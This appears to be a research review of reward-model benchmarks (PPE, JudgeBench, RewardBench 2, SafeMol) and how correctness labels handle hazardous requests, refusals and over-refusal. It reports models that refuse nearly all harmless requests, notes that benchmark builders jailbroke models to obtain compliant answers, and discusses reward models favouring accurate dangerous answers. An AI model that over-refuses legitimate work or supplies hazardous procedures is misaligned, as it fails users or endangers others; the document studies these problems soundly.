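Average accuracy and AUC on the correctness half both tracked these ratings well, and mathematics was the most predictive single source. Accuracy on the human votes tracked them even better. The team reports a correlation of 0.77 between its evaluations and the ratings, but the match is imperfect for individual models. The reward model InternLM2-20B had a correctness accuracy of 63 percent and produced a model rated 1173, while its smaller relative scored 60 percent but produced a higher-rated model, at 1204.

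The correctness metrics did have one advantage over the human votes, because their predictive value did not change when the team adjusted the ratings for answer length and formatting, while that of the votes fell slightly. Frick and colleagues suggest that correctness may be a more robust guide to quality once style is controlled for.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only nine reward models on one base model, and that DPO may not expose the same weaknesses as PPO, in which the model keeps producing new answers, as it does in GRPO. The experiment also provides little evidence about safety, because the researchers removed unsafe prompts from the training set and Chatbot Arena ratings measure which answers visitors liked. A reward model that favoured dangerous answers could have done well on both PPE and Chatbot Arena.

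### Whether experts always prefer the correct answer

Frick and colleagues justify the correctness labels by assuming that "expert humans would always prefer correct answers over incorrect ones". This is reasonable for nearly all of mathematics and programming. Someone who needs a working program has little use for one that fails its tests, however well it reads.

Even on harmless questions, the correct response is not always the better one. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgeProfile* that a response with the right final answer may be harder to read or explain its reasoning less completely than the alternative. A teacher might prefer a careful solution with a slip in the last line to a lucky guess. PPE's 10 percent limit removes many lucky guesses but not all.

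Dangerous requests are a different kind of exception to the assumption that experts prefer correct answers. A chemist choosing which of two routes to a nerve agent a model will send to a stranger would probably prefer the one that doesn't work. The same chemist would prefer the working route if they needed it for authorized defensive research. The assumption holds best when the expert is the person asking, but a reward model in training has to score answers for everyone who might ask.

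Frick and colleagues' assumption also compares only correct and incorrect answers, so it gives no reason to prefer a correct answer to a refusal. But a verifier labels any refusal incorrect, so a reward model that prefers a refusal to a correct answer is marked wrong. An expert could accept the assumption and still disagree with labelling refusals incorrect.

### Five hazardous questions in a hundred

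Suppose that a test has 100 pairs of answers and that five of the questions are hazardous. The figure of 5 percent is invented. In each of the five hazardous pairs, one answer is correct and dangerous and the other is a refusal, which the verifier has labelled incorrect. A harm-blind reward model prefers the answer labelled correct 90 percent of the time. A second reward model is equally good on the other 95 pairs but always prefers the refusals:

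| Pairs | Harm-blind reward model | Refusal-preferring reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 95 ordinary | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| 5 hazardous | 4.5 | 0 |
| Total | 90 | 85.5 |

The second reward model loses 4.5 points for preferring refusals that many developers would want. If the test had no hazardous questions, both models would score 90.

A gap of this size would matter in a ranking. In Frick and colleagues' accuracy results, the third-place reward model scored 64 percent. If it lost all its points on 5 percent of the pairs, it would drop to about 61 percent and seventh place or lower.

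The real share of hazardous questions is unknown. MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects include chemistry, and GPQA consists entirely of science questions, so some items could have both legitimate and harmful uses. But no one appears to have published an audit of either set for dual-use questions, and the share could easily be far below 5 percent.

Refusals may also be too rare in multiple-choice tests to lower a reward model's score much. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives refusal rates on WMDP, the set of questions about weapons-related knowledge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6 percent of the biology questions and 1.7 percent of the chemistry questions, and the other models tested refused none.

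The chemistry figures allow a rough correction to the example. Since gpt-oss-120b answered 73.3 percent of those questions correctly, refusals made up about 6 percent of its unsuccessful responses. If the five hazardous questions followed the same pattern, about 6 percent of their pairs would contain a refusal, and the second reward model would lose about 0.3 points instead of 4.5.

Some models refuse far more often, as Claude Opus 4 did on SecureBio's questions about dangerous pathogens. But if a model refused a question more than 90 percent of the time, fewer than 10 percent of its answers could be correct, and PPE would normally drop the question. The reward model's score could therefore fall most on questions that the answering model refuses often, but less than about 90 percent of the time.

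A cautious reward model could lose points even without any refusals. If both answers to a hazardous question are dangerous and only one is correct, the model might give both a very low score and rank them more or less at random. Its expected score would then be 2.5 on the five pairs and 88 in total.

### JudgeBench

Like PPE, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) labels answers by correctness. It has 350 pairs, each with one objectively correct and one objectively incorrect answer. Of these, 154 cover general knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 programming. The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, which PPE also uses. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues designed the test for language models that act as judges and also used it on reward models.

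GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair, so differences in style give a judge less help. Tan and colleagues kept only questions for which GPT-4o had produced at least one correct and one incorrect answer. They reasoned that a strong model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

The verifiers sometimes rejected correct answers over small differences in format, so the team had GPT-4o mini check each answer again and removed those on which the two checks disagreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it would not have removed refusals, because both checks would presumably mark a refusal as incorrect.

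Tan and colleagues explain more fully than Frick and colleagues what makes one answer better than another. They say a judge should first ask whether the response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and finally whether people would like its style. For example, if the question asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better response than the true statement "1+1=2" because, although wrong, it at least attempts the question.

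Under this ordering, a refusal would usually lose at the first step, before the judge considers correctness. A judge that followed the ordering strictly would prefer even an incorrect recipe for a poison to a refusal. The ordering works well for the puzzles and exam questions in Tan and colleagues' test, but they were not writing about dangerous requests. The ordering would need a step for harm before anyone used it to judge answers to hazardous questions.

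When JudgeBench appeared, even GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on it. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, gives the accuracy of reward models as 59 to 64 percent.

### RewardAgent adds checks to a preference model

Results like these encouraged researchers to build correctness into reward models. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, did this with RewardAgent, a system that adds the results of separate checks to the score of an ordinary preference model:

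r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y)

Here r_RM is the preference model's score for answer y to prompt x, each aᵢ is the result of one check, and λ and wᵢ are weights, which the team set to 1. A language model selects which checks to run based on the prompt.

The team built two checks. The factuality check finds where two answers make different claims, gathers evidence about those claims and scores each answer. The evidence can come from a search engine or a language model's own knowledge. The instruction check looks for firm requirements, such as a maximum length, then writes and runs a short program to test whether the answer meets them.

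With the checks, the version of RewardAgent built on GPT-4o mini chose the correct answer in 68.2 percent of JudgeBench's knowledge pairs, compared with 51.9 percent for the preference model alone. When the team replaced the factuality check with a single score from a language model, the result fell to 52.9 percent, so the gain came from checking specific claims rather than simply from adding another model's score.

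Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on JudgeBench's knowledge pairs, RM-Bench's chat questions, and a new set of 444 instruction-following pairs. They also used a version of RewardAgent to train a small language model, which they evaluated on seven tests of knowledge, truthfulness, instruction-following and conversation. They report no safety results, so we can't tell whether the reward favours dangerous answers or whether the trained model became more willing to give them. The risk they discuss is that RewardAgent may give incorrect rewards.

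The formula allows a safety check, and Peng and colleagues cite OpenAI's rule-based rewards as one possible source of such a signal. But RewardAgent adds its scores with equal weights, so a correct recipe for a poison could gain as much from the factuality check as it lost on safety. OpenAI's safe-completion reward avoids this by multiplying its scores instead of adding them.

### Scores in 2026

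Researchers still use both tests. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, report these results, in percent, for their own reward model, DRM-Multi-8B, and several others:

| Model | PPE correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 75.1 | 73.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o | 67.1 | 59.8 |
| DRM-Multi-8B | 63.8 | 58.6 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61.4 | 53.2 |

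The Skywork model has eight billion parameters but beats the two much larger general-purpose models, both from 2024. Reasoning models can do better as judges. On JudgeBench's knowledge pairs alone, Peng and colleagues report 74.4 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 64.6 percent for GPT-4o.

*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which concerns the criteria that judges and reward models apply, includes both tests among its datasets. *FastGuide* (2026) takes only the questions from JudgeBench, generates new answers and scores those with a reward model.

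Cao and colleagues show how correctness labels can be used to fit a judge as well as test it. They had 21 language models compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and harmfulness, then learned how to weight the attributes to reproduce the labels in a given dataset. PPE was one of the datasets. If the two answers to each question are equally harmless, the labels provide no evidence that harmfulness should count. A judge fitted to these labels could then give harmfulness little weight on questions where it matters.

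### What a narrow test does well

Leaving safety out of PPE's correctness half was a reasonable design choice. Frick and colleagues wanted labels that don't depend on anyone's taste, and a verifier provides them cheaply and consistently. Cao and colleagues' results support using a verifier. When two judges disagreed about which answer was better overall, they agreed about which had the more correct final answer only 66 percent of the time, so labels from judges would be much noisier.

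A single score that mixed correctness with safety could also be harder to interpret. If a reward model scored 80, a developer would not know whether it had trouble with algebra or with dangerous requests. Separate tests avoid this problem, and readers don't have to treat PPE as a safety test. Wang and colleagues, for example, report harmlessness separately using a test called RMB. Their reward model chose the preferred answer in 74.0 percent of harmlessness pairs and 80.8 percent of helpfulness pairs.

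This defence is convincing if developers look at the separate results, but weaker if they choose a reward model by its average score. Wang and colleagues average six scores, and two of them, PPE correctness and JudgeBench, depend on correctness alone. If a reward model that prefers refusals lost 4.5 points on each of these two, its average would fall by 1.5 points, enough that a developer could choose a close competitor instead.

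Frick and colleagues' results also support testing more kinds of prompt. They found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories often predicted its Chatbot Arena rating better than its average score did. They attribute this to a language model's ability to exploit a weakness in any one area during training. PPE's categories include mathematics, programming and several languages, but not dangerous requests, so a weakness in handling those requests would not lower a reward model's PPE score.

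Frick and colleagues say that anyone can add another source to the test if it comes with a verifier. A program that recognizes refusals could be the verifier for requests that a model should decline, though someone would still have to decide which requests those are. Relabelling the five invented pairs so that the refusal counts as correct would raise the cautious reward model's score from 85.5 to 90.5 and lower the harm-blind model's from 90 to 86.

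## RewardBench 2, a reward-model test with a separate safety part

The correctness half of PPE contains no requests that a model ought to decline. RewardBench 2, a newer test of reward models, includes several hundred of them but keeps them apart from its questions about accuracy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe how they built it, mostly at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2). It has 1,865 prompts in six parts:

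| Part | Prompts | Preferred answer | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Has no factual errors | Two language models that agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meets a constraint, such as avoiding a letter | A program |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the right result | A majority vote of models, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Declines the request, wholly or partly | Written rubrics, then a check by hand |
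| Focus | 495 | Stays on the question | The way the team generated the answers |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several equally good answers | A check by hand |

In every part except Ties, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt and is correct if it gives the preferred answer the highest score. A random choice would be correct 25 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in a test that uses pairs.

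### The Safety part

Most of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unpublished questions from real users, but the Safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. Ai2's *evaluation frameworks* says that CoCoNot includes unsafe requests as well as incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate and humanizing ones (those that treat the model as a person).

Malik and colleagues adapted CoCoNot's categories and the rubric for each one. GPT-4o classified answers as compliant or not using these rubrics, some of which allow a partial refusal. Each test item has one answer that declines and three that comply, and the team checked every item by hand. In their published example, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The preferred answer declines and explains the risk of infection, while the other three give instructions.

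Finding answers that complied took some effort because most recent models declined when they should. RewardBench 2 therefore included models with poor safety training, such as dolphin-2.0-mistral-7b, and used special instructions to jailbreak others.

Malik and colleagues dropped four categories on which people disagree about what a model should do: subjective matters, requests beyond the model's input or output formats, underspecified questions and humanizing requests. None of these concerns dangerous knowledge, so dropping them would not have removed a question about nerve agents or malware. But they don't list the categories they kept, and the requests they mention concern the tattoo gun, copyrighted text and people's private details, so it is unclear whether any of the 450 prompts requires expert chemistry, biology or computer security.

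### Accurate and clumsy answers to harmful requests

RewardBench 2 tests accuracy on one set of prompts and refusal on another. A reward model could do well on both by favouring refusals when a prompt sounds dangerous and accurate answers when it doesn't. It could then favour an accurate answer to a technical virology question that sounds like ordinary laboratory work.

The Safety part also doesn't record whether the rejected answers are correct, and some are certainly wrong. For requests about private details, Malik and colleagues told the jailbroken models to invent the answer so that the test would not publish anyone's real address. That was responsible, but it means those items test the reward model only on made-up details. The pool also includes models with only half a billion or one billion parameters, which would probably make mistakes on a difficult technical question.

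As an invented example, suppose 45 of the 450 prompts have an accurate dangerous answer among the three rejected ones, and the rejected answers to the other 405 are all clumsy. One reward model chooses the accurate dangerous answer on all 45 prompts and the refusal everywhere else. A second makes 45 mistakes at random. Both score 90 percent on Safety. If a developer used each to train a capable model whose dangerous answers were usually accurate, the first would reward most of those answers and the second only about one in ten.

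*Reward Modeling*, an online database from Stanford AIMS Lab, has item-by-item results for 188 models on 1,824 of the test's items. If chemists and security experts marked which rejected answers were accurate, anyone could use these results for a first check of whether reward models fail more often on items with an accurate rejected answer. This would help only if the Safety part has enough technical questions.

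### Reward models that prefer every refusal

The preferred answer in the Safety part always declines at least some of the request, so a reward model that ranked every refusal above every other answer would score close to 100 percent. The Safety part therefore can't detect over-refusal.

*RewardBench* (2024), the predecessor of RewardBench 2, checks whether a reward model favours refusing dangerous requests and whether it wrongly favours refusing harmless prompts that contain similar words. *RM-Bench* (2024) splits its safety part in the same way. For harmless but alarming prompts, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the preferred answer comes from GPT-4o. For 284 harmful prompts, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one comes from an uncensored Llama model with eight billion parameters. Like RewardBench 2, RM-Bench does not record whether the harmful answer would work.

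Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, show how much the second kind of prompt can reveal. They trained small reward models on preferences about helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Those trained only on harmlessness had these average scores:

| Test | Prompts to refuse | Prompts to answer |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 97.4% | 11.6% |
| XSTest prompts in the first RewardBench | 98.7% | 5.8% |
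| RewardBench 2, Safety | 69.7% | None |

A developer who saw only the first column might think these models were excellent at safety, although they preferred refusals for nearly every harmless request. Scores were lower on RewardBench 2, perhaps because it offers three wrong answers instead of one and accepts partial refusals, which a model that simply favors "I'm sorry" may miss. But 69.7 percent is still far above chance, and it doesn't reveal the over-refusal.

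RMB, the test that supplied the harmlessness score for Wang and colleagues' reward model, uses prompts from chatbot users and labels from a language model acting as judge. Its labels therefore depend on how that model classifies harm, whereas in RewardBench 2 the researchers checked each Safety item themselves.

### An average of six parts

RewardBench 2's overall score is the unweighted average of its six part scores. A reward model that scored 90 on five parts and 40 on Safety would average 81.7 and rank above one that scored 80 on every part. Even if the first model chose at random on Safety, it would average 79.2, less than a point below the second.

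Something like this occurred among the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained. These two used the same mix of training data but different base models:

| Part | Qwen 7B Instruct | Llama 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Precise instruction following | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Mathematics | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Safety | 79.8 | 89.6 |
| Focus | 81.4 | 90.7 |
| Ties | 87.6 | 76.4 |
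| Overall | 73.3 | 72.8 |

The Qwen model ranks higher even though it makes nearly twice as many mistakes on Safety. Much of its lead comes from Ties, where each prompt counts more than four times as much as a Safety prompt because Ties has so few prompts. If every prompt counted equally, the Llama model would lead, 78.7 to 75.5.

A plain average has some merit because it stops the largest parts from dominating, and no one has to defend a particular weight for mathematics or safety. Malik and colleagues also publish all six scores, so a developer can set a minimum for Safety and compare only the reward models that meet it. But the Safety score is easy to miss when other researchers report only the average. Wang and colleagues use that average as one of six test scores in their own average, which gives Safety a weight of only one thirty-sixth. A reward model could lose 36 points on Safety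 and drop by only one point in their overall average if its other scores stayed the same.

### Scores of the leading reward models

Malik and colleagues list 21 top models. Some are general-purpose language models acting as judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A selection shows how loosely safety tracks the overall score:

| Model | Overall rank | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 84.1 | 96.7 |
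| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 2 | 82.1 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 79.5 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 76.5 | 89.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 15 | 75.3 | 96.9 |

Of the 21 models, the one with the best Safety score ranks 15th overall, and the one with the worst ranks fifth. Safety scores range from 88.1 to 96.9, so they account for at most 1.5 points of the difference between any two models' overall scores. Scores for precise instruction following range from 35.0 to 66.3 and account for up to 5.2 points.

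The comparison may be unfair to Gemini and Claude. Malik and colleagues note that the companies' filters may have blocked some of the Safety requests, so a judge could lose points because its provider was cautious.

The top result may also overstate how good the model is. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong labels in seven tests, including RewardBench 2. The method flags a label when stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to disagree with it. On the flagged items, the top-ranked Skywork model agreed with the apparently wrong labels 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for similar models. Its training data may have accidentally included test items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such tests. Land and Bikel can't tell which from the answers alone.

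They also removed 1,685 items on which every general-purpose model gave the same answer, a large share of them safety items. This agreement suggests that many of the requests are clear cases. But *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that reward models were fragile on safety prompts when the inputs were altered, and this weakness showed more on RewardBench 2 than on RM-Bench. High scores on the original wording may therefore overstate how reliable these models are.

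### Whether the scores predict the results of training

Malik and colleagues tested in two ways whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in practice. In the first, a language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' overall RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. The seven tests covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and chat, but none measured refusal of dangerous requests.

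The second experiment used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine of the reward models shared its lineage and had learned from similar prompts. Those nine scored from 49.8 to 68.7 on RewardBench 2, yet the language models trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on the tasks. A reward model built on a different base had the highest RewardBench 2 score of the 17, 72.9, but the language model trained with it averaged only 54.5.

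A low score did give some warning, since three deliberately bad reward models mostly produced poor results. Above that level, the match between the reward model and the model in training mattered more than the score. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than simply download the top scorer. They report no separate safety results for the trained models, so a high Safety score has no demonstrated link to safer behaviour after training.

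The overall score also gives much the same information as the correctness score from PPE, a test without a safety part. Across the 17 reward models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.95. Without the three bad models, which inflate the figure, the correlation is still about 0.81.

### SafeMol separates attempts from working procedures

*SafeMol*, the safety-training method that resisted attacks while refusing few legitimate requests about hazardous molecules, comes with a chemistry test from September 2026 that records what RewardBench 2 leaves out. The test is for models that write answers, not for reward models. Its questions cover 618 hazardous molecules: 291 controlled drugs, 264 chemical weapons or poisons, and 63 explosives.

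Each dangerous molecule appears in two kinds of request. The model should refuse the first, which asks for an experimental procedure to make the molecule, and answer the second, which sets a legitimate task about it. A model therefore can't succeed by refusing whenever it recognizes a dangerous molecule's name. A third kind asks for procedures involving harmless molecules. The final test has 100 requests of each of the first two kinds and 122 of the third.

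GPT-4o judges the answers, and the researchers review its verdicts. For harmful requests, it applies two separate labels. An answer counts as an attempt if it cooperates in any substantial way, even incorrectly, and as a process success only if it gives a coherent and substantially correct procedure. GPT-4o also rates from 0 to 10 how far the answer advances the dangerous goal. A separate measure covers needless refusals, which don't include wrong answers to legitimate questions.

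The table gives results for two general models and for Omni-Mol, a chemistry model that can read a molecule's structure as well as text:

| Model and input | Harmful: attempted | Harmful: substantially correct | Legitimate, hazardous molecule: refused | Harmless procedure: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text | 64% | 36% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, text | 0% | 0% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Omni-Mol, text | 50% | 38% | 2% | 0% |
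| Omni-Mol, text and structure | 92% | 66% | 5% | 0% |
| Omni-Mol with SafeMol, text | 0% | 0% | 1% | 15.6% |
| Omni-Mol with SafeMol, text and structure | 2% | 0% | 1% | 10.7% |

The small Llama model would look perfectly safe if the test counted only harmful requests, but it refused every harmless procedure. The two harm labels can also differ. ReactXT, another chemistry model, attempted 46 percent of the harmful requests when given the structures, but none of its procedures was substantially correct. A correctness reward could teach it to write correct ones, so for a developer planning further training, the attempts are as important a warning as the successes.

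SafeMol's training also led models to refuse some requests for harmless procedures. Omni-Mol went from refusing none of them to refusing more than one in ten, and between 25 and 30 percent when the wording was new to it. The molecules in the refused requests resembled hazardous ones only slightly more than the others did. A likely reason for the refusals is that all the harmful training requests asked for procedures, so the model became more prone to refuse procedures in general. ReactXT refused more than a third of the harmless requests after the same training.

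GPT-4o assigns the correctness label without an answer key, and nobody tested the procedures in a laboratory. The label therefore shows only whether a procedure looks right to a language model and a reviewer.

### One question with four answers

A reward-model test could combine SafeMol's two labels with the four-answer format of RewardBench 2. Each item would take one expert question with a hazardous answer and offer a correct hazardous answer, an incorrect one that attempts the same thing, a safe partial answer and a refusal. The test would then compare the answers in pairs:

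| Comparison | Answer to prefer | What a wrong choice would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or incorrect hazardous answer | Refusal | Little resistance even to clumsy answers |
| Refusal or correct hazardous answer | Refusal | Accuracy outweighs harm |
| Safe partial answer or correct hazardous answer | Partial answer | Completeness outweighs harm |
| Safe partial answer or refusal | Partial answer | A taste for over-refusal |

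The first two rows together measure what the existing safety parts miss. Suppose a reward model prefers the refusal to the incorrect answer 95 percent of the time, but to the correct answer only 60 percent of the time. The 35-point gap is the effect of accuracy, because the question and the refusal are the same in both comparisons.

Scoring only the top choice, as most of RewardBench 2 does, would not be enough. A reward model could give the partial answer 1.0, the correct hazardous answer 0.8, the refusal 0.2 and the incorrect answer 0.1. It would earn the point because the partial answer, which is the right winner, scores highest. But in GRPO training, the hazardous answer would get an advantage of +0.72 and the refusal −0.85. If the group contained no partial answer, the hazardous answer would score highest.

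All four answers should also come from the same model and be similar in length and polish, so that a reward model can't score the dangerous ones lower just because they are badly written. Malik and colleagues took this precaution in their instruction-following part, where an answer can be good in one respect and bad in another.

Each hazardous question would need to be paired with a harmless one from the same field and of similar difficulty. For the harmless question, the correct answer should score higher than both the incorrect answer and the refusal. SafeMol's paired requests are a template for this. Without the harmless questions, a reward model could do well on the test by giving every detailed chemistry answer a low score.

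Each answer would need at least three separate labels, for correctness, harm and refusal. *Jev-as-a-Reward* labels harm, refusal and helpfulness separately, with a five-level scale for helpfulness. But it counts a sanitized answer as a refusal, so it could put a safe partial answer in the same class as a flat refusal, and a joint test would have to distinguish the two.

People will disagree about some of these labels, especially about how much a safe partial answer may contain. Malik and colleagues avoided such disputes by dropping contested categories. That is sensible for a general benchmark, but this test needs questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, which are often contested. The developers could state a policy and an assumed user with each item. BioTIER, for example, assumes the user is a member of the public. The developers would also need people to review apparent labelling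 errors, because Land and Bikel's method could flag a valid label as wrong if strong reward models all favoured the accurate but hazardous answer.

The largest practical problem is that the test would contain accurate dangerous answers. Its developers could ask about precursors to the most dangerous knowledge, as the WMDP team did, and restrict access to the answers, as SecureBio does with its virology questions. They could also run submitted reward models themselves and publish only the scores. Each precaution makes the test harder for outsiders to check, and questions about precursor knowledge may not show how a reward model scores the most dangerous answers.
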